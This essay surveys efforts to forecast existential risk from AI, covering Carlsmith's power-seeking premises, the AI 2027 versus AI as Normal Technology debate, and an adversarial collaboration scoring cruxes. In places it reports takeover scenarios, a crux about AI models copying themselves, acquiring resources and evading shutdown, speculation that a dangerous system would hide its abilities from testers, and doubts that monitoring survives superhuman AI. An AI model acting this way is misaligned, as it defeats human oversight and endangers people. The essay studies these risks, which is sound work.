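Open Philanthropy asked a dozen philosophers, AI researchers and others to review the report. It later funded a project in which Good Judgment collected forecasts from superforecasters. They first worked alone, then questioned each other's views on a shared platform, and updated their answers in May 2023. Carlsmith published the results in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023). The table compares his original probabilities with the superforecasters' medians and with those of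 two reviewers, Ben Garfinkel and Eli Lifland. Garfinkel studies AI governance, and Lifland later co-wrote the AI Futures Project's forecasts. Each probability assumes that all the premises above it are true.

| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Garfinkel | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It will be possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 80% | 30% | 65% |
| There will be strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | 80% | 90% |
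| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% | 15% | 75% |
| Some systems in use will seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 50% | 90% |
| This will grow until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5% | 30% | 80% |
| The disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 40% | 75% | 95% |
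| All six multiplied together | 5% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 30% |
| Overall probability the forecasters gave | 5% | 1% | 0.4% | 30% |

Carlsmith's calculation was 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5%. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the answer ranged from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. The note gives only the new total, so readers can't tell which premises he had changed his mind about.

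The advantage of estimating each premise separately is clearest when two people give the same total. The philosopher David Wallace and an anonymous software engineer on an AI research team both put the overall risk at 2%. Wallace thought there was only a 10% chance that APS systems would be possible by 2070, but a 95% chance that they would cause great damage if the earlier premises held. The engineer put these chances at 90% and 10%. If they had given only their totals, they would have appeared to agree, even though the arrival of APS systems would alarm Wallace far more than the engineer.

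All these estimates are at least three years old, and forecasts for the first premise have probably risen since.

The superforecasters were more confident than Carlsmith that APS systems would be possible, that people would have strong reasons to build them, and that safe ones would be much harder to build. They mainly disagreed with him about what would happen afterwards, and most of all about whether the damage would grow into permanent disempowerment. Carlsmith's probability for that step was 40%, eight times theirs. If the superforecasters had accepted his figure and kept their other answers, the product of their probabilities would have risen from 0.2% to about 1.7%.

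The crux is therefore whether humanity could regain control after power-seeking AI had already done enormous damage. Carlsmith pointed out that a trillion dollars is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, so a disaster of that size would not necessarily lead to total defeat. But he also thought that a world where AI had done that much damage would be in serious trouble.

The reviewers disagreed on this question. Leopold Aschenbrenner gave disempowerment a 20% chance because he expected cybersecurity, control over computing power and help from other AI systems to make correction fairly easy. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, gave it a 95% chance. He saw many ways the world might get no useful warning, and he doubted that it would respond well. Knowing how neural networks learn helps only a little in deciding between these forecasts. Experience with large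 cyberattacks or other fast-moving emergencies is also relevant.

Aschenbrenner gave the final premise 50%, partly because the AI systems that took over might have better values than humans. Carlsmith considered this largely a question of ethics, so he was less willing to defer to the superforecasters' 40%. No event could show who was right, so the premise isn't a forecast, and success in forecasting tournaments doesn't qualify someone to judge it.

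Readers who meet these premises second-hand may be reading different claims. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) lists Carlsmith's premises beside its own and warns that the two lists are not identical. One of Carlsmith's premises compares how hard it is to build two kinds of system, while the review's counterpart is that some capable systems will develop goals that conflict with human ones. Someone could give the review's version 90% and Carlsmith's 40% without contradiction. Thorstad keeps Carlsmith's wording but drops the condition that the earlier premises are true. This doesn't matter in a philosophical discussion, but it would make it invalid to multiply the premises' probabilities.

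### The multiple-stage objection

The chance that several things all happen is the chance of the first, times the chance of the second if the first happens, and so on. For three events, this is P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B), where the vertical bar means "given". The formula is correct, but Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* that people who use it tend to get answers that are much too low. Yudkowsky has long warned about the dangers of AI, although his main example was an election.

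In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages Trump would have to pass and gave him a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to a little under 2%. Once Trump had passed four, the same method gave him a 25% chance of passing the last two. Prediction markets gave him 74%, and he won the nomination.

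Yudkowsky thought that Silver had probably failed to imagine how much he would learn from Trump's early successes. If an unlikely candidate has won four stages, the forecaster was probably wrong about the voters and should raise the candidate's chances at the remaining stages. People find it hard to change their minds this much about something that is still hypothetical. They also avoid probabilities close to 100%, so anyone who adds enough stages can make almost any outcome look improbable. Ten stages at 80% each give a combined probability of about 11%. People may also overlook routes to the outcome that skip some of the stages.

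One surprising election doesn't show that the method usually fails. Yudkowsky had also criticised the programmer Jeff Kaufman for multiplying many probabilities to estimate the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work. Kaufman replied that his probabilities did account for the earlier stages. He also wanted to see more examples of people using the method, and whether it had helped them, before calling it a fallacy.

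Carlsmith discussed these dangers in his report and conceded that a catastrophe could happen even if some of his premises were false, for instance if people built APS systems out of scientific curiosity without any strong incentive. He therefore treated 5% as a lower bound and said he would add perhaps one or two percentage points for such cases.

He also rewrote the argument with only three premises. He gave a 65% chance that APS systems would be possible, a 35% chance that safe ones would be much harder to build, and a 20% chance that unsafe ones would then cause an existential catastrophe. The product is again about 5%. But this is not much of a test because, as he admitted, he had deliberately kept his probabilities consistent and was used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

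His better reply, in the comments on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, is that using fewer premises can also mislead, because it can hide how many separate things have to go wrong. A person asked directly about an AI catastrophe may picture one vivid story and forget how many steps it contains.

Several reviewers thought the list was the wrong way round. Nate Soares agreed that the risk was at least 5%, but wrote in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that this figure was much too low and put his own estimate above 77%. He thought many things had to happen together for survival, not for catastrophe. Lifland made a related complaint in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. Carlsmith had asked whether the world would avoid a catastrophe, and Lifland thought it more natural to ask whether the world would reach a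 state in which catastrophe was extremely unlikely.

Whether a forecaster lists the requirements for catastrophe or for survival can matter more than any single probability. Suppose a catastrophe requires five things to happen, each with an 80% chance given the ones before. The risk is then 33%. If survival requires five such things, the chance of survival is 33% and the risk is 67%. Reversing the list doesn't remove the bias. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes how an estimate can become too high when someone lists many alternative routes to an outcome and adds up their probabilities.

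The 2023 project gives some evidence of the effect's size, since its organisers asked whether multiplying the premises' probabilities gave a different answer from estimating the total directly. The superforecasters' overall estimate of 1% was about five times the product of their median estimates for the premises. Kokotajlo, one of the earlier reviewers, gave the premises probabilities that multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. Both differences are in the direction Yudkowsky would expect.

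These gaps have other possible explanations, though. Kokotajlo may have been counting catastrophes that don't fit the six premises. Part of the superforecasters' gap could come from using medians. Suppose one forecaster gives two premises 90% and 20%, another gives them 20% and 90%, and a third gives both 20%. The median for each premise is 20%, and these multiply to 4%, but two of the three forecasters would calculate 18%. Even if the entire gap were due to the multiple-stage effect, correcting for it would bring the superforecasters only to 1%, well below Carlsmith's 5%.

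### Why Carlsmith moved only a little

Carlsmith moved only a little towards the superforecasters' view. He had found few of their written arguments persuasive. He was unsure how far to trust their numbers on questions about the distant future, where they have less of a track record. He already knew that many thoughtful people considered the risk lower than he did.

He still felt obliged to lower his estimate a little. If the superforecasters had given higher numbers than his, he would have become more confident in his view, so he could not consistently ignore their lower ones. How far he should move depended on how surprising the result was, and he had thought their numbers would probably be lower.

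Breaking the argument into parts showed both sides where they differed but did not lead them to agree. Carlsmith suspected that much of the disagreement was about how much weight to give each consideration rather than which considerations mattered. He wrote that this kind of judgement is hard to argue about and may be where successful forecasters have their greatest advantage.

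## Conflicting pictures of how technology changes the world

Breaking an argument into premises works best when the two sides can examine each premise separately. Some forecasters hold mutually supporting beliefs about what drives technological change, which past cases are comparable and which measurements matter. Refuting one of these beliefs may achieve little, because the forecaster's other beliefs make the refuted one seem either still right or unimportant.

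Two works published within two weeks of each other in April 2025 became the standard example of this conflict. "AI 2027" is a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others at the AI Futures Project. "AI as Normal Technology" is an essay by Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and his colleague Sayash Kapoor. The two groups have debated in public, exchanged long replies and written an article together, leaving an unusually full record of what each thinks the other has missed.

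### A feedback loop and a slow chain

The scenario "AI 2027" starts inside AI companies. AI agents take over programming and then the rest of AI research, and each generation of AI helps to design a better one, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The mathematician I. J. Good predicted in 1965 that this process would cause an "intelligence explosion" (Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*). In the scenario, recursive self-improvement leads to superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, during 2027. In one possible ending, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, AI agents kill everyone by mid-2030 to make room for solar panels and data centres.

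*AI 2027* describes faster progress than its authors thought most likely. Scott Alexander, a blogger and one of the authors, wrote in *Introducing AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten that Kokotajlo's median date for the intelligence explosion had already moved to 2028, and that the others had later medians. He suggested reading the scenario as an 80th-percentile fast case, meaning there was about a one-in-five chance that things would go at least that fast.

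Narayanan and Kapoor start from the history of earlier technologies. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they use "normal" to include technologies as important as electricity and the internet. They divide the path from the laboratory to society into four stages: researchers develop a method, companies build products with it, people learn to use the products, and organisations and laws change to make full use of them. Different factors limit the speed of each stage, and the last is often the slowest. Their example is air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks of not replacing it.

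On this view, AI helps or harms people only when somebody uses it, so its abilities can improve quickly while society changes slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore told readers not to find their thesis more convincing because a new model was disappointing, or less convincing because of a breakthrough. This advice is consistent with their view, but it means that most news about AI can't count against the thesis. Only evidence about how people and organisations use AI can, and the two sides also interpret that evidence differently.

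### Why each side thinks the other misses the point

In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor tried to explain the difficulty in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology. They described a worldview as a "tight bundle" of assumptions, vocabulary, ways of interpreting evidence, predictions and perhaps values. The "AI 2027" team often asked them what the world would look like in 2027, and they answered that it would look much like 2025. The team then asked about 2035 or 2045, and saw their lack of a scenario as a weakness. Narayanan and Kapoor think such scenarios make sense only to people who already hold the other worldview. They expect human and political choices to make very different futures possible.

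Narayanan and Kapoor think a middle ground is hard to find because a person who combines parts of both accounts may end up contradicting themselves. For example, someone might accept an intelligence explosion in 2027 but expect companies to take the next forty years to learn to use the results. They would then have to explain why superintelligent systems couldn't help the companies learn faster. Narayanan and Kapoor added that if their own account is wrong, it is probably wrong about everything at once.

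Their own article suggests that the views in each bundle are less closely connected than this. They wrote that their arguments about the economy and about safety hardly overlap, so a reader can coherently accept one and reject the other. There are also intermediate positions on self-improvement. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) expects AI tools to bring a year or more of rapid progress in AI research, but he doesn't think this will lead to a fast takeoff.

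Alexander had replied to the original essay in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The reply calls the main disagreement "paradigmatic". The project expected AI to start improving itself within two to ten years, and thought the resulting systems would be so capable that any calculation of what AI can't do would be irrelevant. Its strongest answer to Narayanan and Kapoor was therefore "our entire corpus", meaning all its published forecasts of when self-improvement would happen and how fast it would go. The project considered self-improvement the "key point of disagreement", but Alexander noticed that it was a side issue in the original essay.

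Narayanan and Kapoor answered that AI self-improvement was a sideshow because their argument did not depend on it. In their view, the main obstacles to building and using powerful AI lie outside the AI, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. They decided not to reply point by point because they thought Alexander's response mostly "talks past us" and that they would probably do the same to him.

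One exchange shows how this happens. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections, because chance limits how accurate anyone can be and good human teams are already close to that limit. Alexander objected that there was no reason for evolution to have put human ability at the limit, and that the best human forecasting had kept improving since the 1980s. But Narayanan and Kapoor count tools, including AI, as part of human ability, so they saw this improvement as support for their view. They had also never based their claim on biology. Alexander conceded that they had chosen their example well and that there might not be much room for improvement. After several readings, Narayanan and Kapoor still couldn't work out where they and Alexander disagreed.

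The two sides also disagree about how people use AI today. In 2025 Alexander cited a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and as a doctor himself he found the figure believable. Narayanan and Kapoor cited an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but often for tasks like transcribing notes. In 2024 only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% a year earlier.

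These surveys asked about different uses, so their figures don't directly conflict. The deeper disagreement is over what to measure. Narayanan and Kapoor want to know how long people use AI and what they use it for. They cited a finding that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for at most 3.5% of working hours. Alexander thinks hours can be a misleading measure, since a government official could get a tariff policy from a chatbot in a single session. He also expects the boldest users to set the pace of change, while Narayanan and Kapoor drew many of their examples from cautious institutions such as hospitals and courts.

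### What they agreed on in November 2025

In July 2025, one author from each side and a mediator, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini, attended a workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre in Washington. They spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none. Carlini then drafted an article with Narayanan, Kapoor, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen, another author of "AI 2027". Asterisk published it in November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

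The six writers first agreed to define "strong AGI" as AI systems that learn, adapt, work independently and coordinate at least as well as the best humans, and that can do virtually everything humans can do, faster and more cheaply. They then agreed that AI will behave like a normal technology until strong AGI exists, but that the results will not be normal at all if somebody develops and deploys strong AGI within the next decade.

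The first forecast relies on the idea of a bottleneck. When AI takes over part of a job, people move to the parts it can't yet do, and those parts limit how fast the whole job gets done. The writers applied this to AI research and expected partial automation to speed it up, though not dramatically. "AI 2027" added in a footnote that AI might stop being normal somewhat before strong AGI arrived.

All six also agreed that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029 and that the world would still look much the same early that year, with people doing most jobs and AI unable to discover new science independently. They thought a single AI system might beat human experts on nearly every existing benchmark by 2027 or 2028, but none would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. High benchmark scores are therefore weak evidence for either account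 over the other.

Many of the 11 points of agreement concern policy. The writers wanted independent audits, whistleblower protections, and government staff who understand AI. They agreed that nobody yet knows how to make AI reliably share human values, and that current AI should not have independent control of nuclear weapons or other critical systems. They also wanted governments to watch for an intelligence explosion that a company might keep secret.

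Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that any company could create strong AGI in a laboratory by training larger models. They thought it would have to develop through use in the real world, which would limit how fast it could advance, and they expected humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen, by contrast, saw existing systems as early signs of strong AGI and thought it would more likely than not arrive within a decade. They also expected the safeguards that Narayanan and Kapoor favour, such as monitoring, to fail once AI became much more capable than its overseers.

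### Whether the dispute comes down to one crux

One possible crux is whether automating AI research would rapidly make AI much more capable. This is clearly a crux for the AI Futures Project, because its scenario would lose its central mechanism if companies automated their research and progress hardly accelerated.

It is less clear whether recursive self-improvement is a crux for Narayanan and Kapoor. They designed their argument for slow impact to hold even if AI methods improve arbitrarily fast, but they concede in a footnote to their newsletter article that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happens. That makes it at least a weak crux for them, however they describe it.

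The phrase "recursive self-improvement" also covers several steps. First, AI must become able to do AI research without people. That research must then produce AI that is better than experts at nearly everything else, including work for which there is little data. Finally, this AI must change the world outside the companies that own it. The AI Futures Project expects all three steps to follow quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt each of them, but they could be right about the third even if they are wrong about the first.

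The dispute over the second step is largely about how much AI can learn from limited experience. Narayanan and Kapoor compared self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that became better at chess than any human after playing against itself for a few hours. The cars took more than two decades to develop because safety limited how quickly developers could expose them to real roads. New drugs and economic policies also require slow experiments on people. Alexander replied that a teenager learns to drive in a few months. He argued that the cars took so long because they learned little from each hour of driving, and he saw no reason why future AI shouldn't learn at least as efficiently as a human.

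This question is much narrower than the future of technology, and the answer matters to both sides. If AI systems could learn unfamiliar practical work from a few examples, Narayanan and Kapoor would lose a main reason for thinking that strong AGI has to develop slowly. If the systems still needed enormous amounts of experience, an intelligence explosion might produce AI systems that were superb at AI research but mediocre at much else.

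But it would leave the third step open. A hospital regulator may insist on the same trials however quickly an AI learns medicine. Alexander thinks such institutions matter less than they seem to, because AI only has to spread quickly within AI companies, government and the armed forces, and superintelligent AI could then help cut red tape elsewhere. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can and should keep such limits in place. Forecasts of economic growth also depend on who is right. So the dispute appears to be about how much real-world experience AI needs, and whether institutions can slow down an AI that needs very little.

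### How the scenario's authors changed their dates

The AI Futures Project has regularly compared its scenario with events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress on the scenario's numerical measures was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. A July update raised the estimate to about 75%. The February figure would also have been 75% if they had averaged over individual predictions instead of categories.

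Individual results varied. The scenario had predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software problems, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The measure closest to the scenario's central mechanism, how much AI speeds up AI research, was behind schedule, mainly because Lifland and Kokotajlo had lowered their estimate of how much AI had been helping in early 2025. They graded their own predictions, but they published a spreadsheet of every numerical prediction and result.

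Their forecasts moved later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company has reached this milestone when it would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead shortened their forecasts only slightly (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). The table covers several milestones, so not all its dates are directly comparable.

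| Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Strong AGI | Median of 2028 for Kokotajlo, 2031 for Lifland and for Larsen |
| November 2025 | Strong AGI | Median of 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2035 for Lifland, 2033 for Larsen |
| February 2026 | Full automation of coding | Median of 2029 for Kokotajlo, early 2030s for Lifland |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Median of mid-2028 for Kokotajlo |
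| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% chance before 2029 for Kokotajlo |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 for all the update's authors |

The November update gave a 35–65% chance that AI roughly matching what the joint article had called strong AGI would arrive before 2028. Within a year, one side had therefore abandoned the shared expectation that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, and the two groups now clearly disagree about the near future.

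### The evidence for the November forecast

The main evidence came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was progressing at about twice the historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would have been unsurprising. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, which is consistent with attributing 80% of a doubling to AI (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7). This speed-up was five months ahead of the "AI 2027" scenario, after being behind it in February.

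It also surprised them, because less than three months earlier even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November. When they kept only the runs of the model that matched the new estimate, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher became February 2027. Simpler methods gave later dates. Extending a chart of how many research tasks Anthropic had automated gave late 2027, and extending staff reports of how much AI helped them gave mid-2028.

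These methods agree fairly well, but they are not independent, because they rely heavily on information from Anthropic and on self-reports from people who use AI at work. Salvaggio notes that Anthropic commissioned METR's report and redacted the evidence METR had found most useful, supposedly because it might help competitors. The company was also about to sell shares to the public. Outsiders can't check the most important part of the estimate, though none of this makes it wrong. The AI Futures Project's own model had also just failed badly, and the group had only preliminary ideas about why.

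Even if the estimate is right, it mostly concerns the first of the three steps. Karthik Tadepalli had largely endorsed METR's findings before he wrote *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), where he points out that they don't show whether automated AI research will lead to AI that beats experts in other fields. That is the step people with longer timelines dispute. He also thinks Anthropic's extra computing power for experiments probably explains some of the acceleration.

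Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the evidence reaches somewhat further. He describes self-improvement as a loop in which more capable AI supplies more research labour, the labour increases total research effort, and the effort produces more capable AI. An intelligence explosion requires the loop to keep accelerating even with a fixed amount of computing power. METR's findings suggest that the first link is much stronger than he had believed. They are weaker evidence about the second link, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow research later. The third link looks slightly stronger than before. He therefore revised his views strongly on how soon companies will automate AI research, but only moderately on whether an explosion will follow.

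Davidson tracks AI capability with an Epoch AI index that combines benchmark scores. A faster rise in that index would not settle whether AI can learn practical work from little experience, which is what the two original camps disagree about.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor said in 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor rely more on tests in which AI agents do research on their own. They argued in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (AI as Normal Technology) that most evaluations use narrow tasks with answers that are easy to check. In their own tests, agents had six days to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but expert reviewers rejected the papers they produced. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently found. The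 best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain.

These results are compatible with METR's. An AI system can greatly speed up a team that chooses the questions and judges the results, and still do poor research when it has to make those decisions alone. The disagreement is about how long that weakness will last. Two papers and one training method are too few to show a trend.

Narayanan also looked at a chart of automated research tasks that Anthropic had published, apparently the same one that the AI Futures Project extended to late 2027. He saw no sign in it of an approaching intelligence explosion. He compared research to software engineering, where AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies. Teams release software moderately faster, but they still need people, and it is unclear how much better off the users are. He expects the same in research, because even when AI does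 every task that someone can specify, humans will still have to do the work between those tasks, which nobody can specify. The AI Futures Project uses the trend towards full automation to judge how soon an intelligence explosion will come, whereas Narayanan expects the remaining human work to limit how fast research advances.

He and Kapoor have nevertheless started to give self-improvement more weight than they did in 2025. In his July conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said that their framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement. He still denied that any achievement in a laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work. On 10 November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a new research organisation in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. The organisation will measure progress towards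 self-improvement, repeating the tests of open-ended research with newer models.

Kapoor and colleagues also plan to study the obstacles outside AI companies, for example in medicine. Some people expect superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases quickly, and others reply that clinical trials will still take years. Kapoor and colleagues accept the reply but want to know whether regulators and researchers could make trials faster, for instance by testing some drugs in computer simulations. If trials can be shortened safely, their reason for expecting slow progress in medicine is weaker.

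## Whether two camps could find what divides them on extinction risk

The AI Futures Project and its critics looked for their differences mostly in essays, with one short workshop. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a more controlled search in April and May 2023, paying 22 people who disagreed sharply about the danger of AI to spend eight weeks looking for cruxes together. It then calculated how much each crux mattered to them. In this method, called adversarial collaboration, opponents show that they can state each other's views fairly and try to agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds.

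In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (March 2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues reported that the camps had hardly converged. By the end, the median member of the concerned camp gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.12%. The researchers considered four explanations: that the camps hadn't understood each other, expected different events before 2030, expected different events in the long run, and disagreed about how to reason about the future. A journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in *Risk Analysis* in December 2025.

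### Who took part and how long they argued

The project followed up on the XPT, where experts and superforecasters still disagreed after months of discussion. Some readers blamed the format. Scott Alexander, for example, suspected that many participants had never been properly exposed to the arguments about AI, which was only one of a dozen topics.

The institute therefore chose people who could argue well and gave them a single subject. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts from the XPT, all of whom had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field, and the organisers expected each of them to give more than 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of them.

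An "existential catastrophe" meant either human extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the population stayed below one million or the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year.

The sceptics began by reading essays on AI risk, and most questioned specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Both camps debated on a private forum, and every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. On these calls they summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

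The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned camp's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but three of the six gave a reason that had little to do with the sceptics. GPT-4 had just come out, and politicians and the public were taking the risk more seriously than these three had expected.

### Whether they understood each other

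At the end, the organisers asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. The sceptics' own list included the points that many things would have to go wrong together, that killing every human is hard, and that theories deserve little weight without real examples. Concerned participants attributed the same points to them. The sceptics correctly reported the concerned camp's fears that alignment (getting AI to pursue the goals people intend) is technically hard, that competition makes companies careless, and that AI systems with very different goals might all seek power.

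Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that misunderstanding was probably not the main problem. The evidence is reasonable but not decisive, because the organisers judged the match themselves, and a person can repeat an argument without appreciating its strength. Some participants still complained that the other side misunderstood them.

Discussion may also be a weak way to change minds. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations said they or their opponent had changed their beliefs, 24% said nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated. Some of those scholars had run new studies with their opponents, whereas the 22 forecasters had only arguments and the news to go on.

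### How to score a crux

Participants and staff proposed about 250 cruxes, and the organisers turned the most promising into 37 forecasting questions. All but one would have an answer by about 2030. For each question, participants gave the probability that the answer would be yes, and the probability of an existential catastrophe if it was. Their probability of a catastrophe if the answer was no could then be calculated.

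Write U for the catastrophe and C for a "yes" on the crux. The value of information (VOI) measures how far a person should expect the answer to move their own forecast:

VOI = P(C) × KL(P(U | C) ‖ P(U)) + P(not C) × KL(P(U | not C) ‖ P(U))

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability is from another:

KL(p ‖ q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Rosenberg and colleagues chose a logarithmic score because many participants gave very low probabilities, and they thought a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often mattered more than a move from 15% to 18%. But their formula still scores the second move nearly nine times as high as the first, compared with 30 times if it counted percentage points. It also uses P(C) and P(not C) as weights, so a terrifying event scores low if the forecaster is almost sure it won't happen.

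A second score, the value of discrimination (VOD), measures how far the answer should narrow the gap between two people. If their forecasts are a and b, the gap between them is D = KL(a ‖ b) + KL(b ‖ a). Then:

VOD = D now − [P(C) × D if C + P(not C) × D if not C]

The two people usually disagree about P(C) as well, so the formula uses the geometric mean of their odds. A negative VOD means the answer should widen their disagreement.

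The question with the best VOD was whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources, and evade shutdown outside a controlled setting. The median pair on this question was a sceptic with the pseudonym Blake and a concerned participant called Yael. Blake put the chance of a "yes" at 15% and Yael put it at 31.5%, which makes the compromise 22.2%.

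| | Blake's forecast of catastrophe | Yael's forecast | Gap in percentage points | D (base-10 logarithms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 | 0.493 |
| If the answer is yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 | 0.696 |
| If the answer is no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 | 0.401 |

For Yael alone, the VOI of the METR question is 0.315 × 0.00664 + 0.685 × 0.00157 ≈ 0.0032. That is about 1.35% of the VOI of learning for certain whether the catastrophe would happen, which is 0.234 for her.

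For Blake and Yael, the expected gap after the answer is 0.222 × 0.696 + 0.778 × 0.401 ≈ 0.466. Using unrounded figures, this is 5.35% less than the gap of 0.493 before the answer. Rosenberg and colleagues applied this percentage to the 22.7 points between the two forecasters and reported that the best crux would close about 1.2 points. Averaging the gaps directly in points gives a reduction of about 1.0.

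The expected gap narrows only because the formula assumes that the truth about METR's findings lies somewhere between Yael's view and Blake's. If the calculation used Yael's 31.5% for a "yes", the expected gap would stay at 22.7 points. She can't expect her own forecast to fall, because a consistent forecaster who expected to become less worried would already be less worried.

### Few answers due by 2030 would move both camps

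The METR question was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant, and no other question was best for more than seven pairs. In the most likely case, METR finds nothing, and the concerned participants become somewhat less worried while the sceptics barely change their views.

The table gives each camp's median answers to some of the questions. Each median comes from a separate set of answers, so the figures in a row may not fit together exactly.

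| Question, to be answered by about 2030 | Chance of yes: concerned / sceptics | Concerned forecast of catastrophe: if yes / if no | Sceptical forecast: if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds the three abilities | 25% / 1% | 25% / 23% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% / 3% | 6% / 32% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| The median XPT superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 28% / 17% | 1% / 0.02% |
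| Experts chosen by the concerned camp accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% / 5% | 2% / 24% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for a year | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 19% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| The US government requires testing before AI systems are released | 80% / 10% | 21% / 21% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

Each camp's most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues doubted that this was simple deference, because if people whose reasoning you trust become much less worried, they have probably seen evidence that would persuade you too. But the median sceptic gave no weight to alignment researchers changing their minds. That question would widen the gap by about 10% for its median pair, because the concerned member would probably become slightly more worried when the researchers didn't change their minds, while the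 sceptic's view would stay the same.

Questions on several popular topics scored zero for the median person in both camps, including faster US economic growth and whether AI would become a partisan issue. Some scored zero because they were poorly worded. Both camps thought it important whether AI systems with different goals tend to seek power, but a question about four peer-reviewed examples of this scored zero. One participant objected that everything depended on who judged the examples.

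Participants disagreed even about what a "yes" on the METR question would imply. Most would have treated it as bad news, and the sceptic Kim's forecast would have risen from 0.02% to 5%. But Ume, in the concerned camp, would have dropped from 60% to 3%, reasoning that a dangerous system clever enough to do these things would be foolish to show them to its testers, so a system that did show them would probably be safe.

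It is hard to say whether 5% is disappointing, since nobody had scored the cruxes of another dispute in this way. The sceptics' low starting point also limits how far any question can be expected to move their forecasts. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 10% chance of later raising it to 1%. The organisers never asked how participants would respond if several surprising things happened together, which might move them much further than any single answer.

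### The next thousand years

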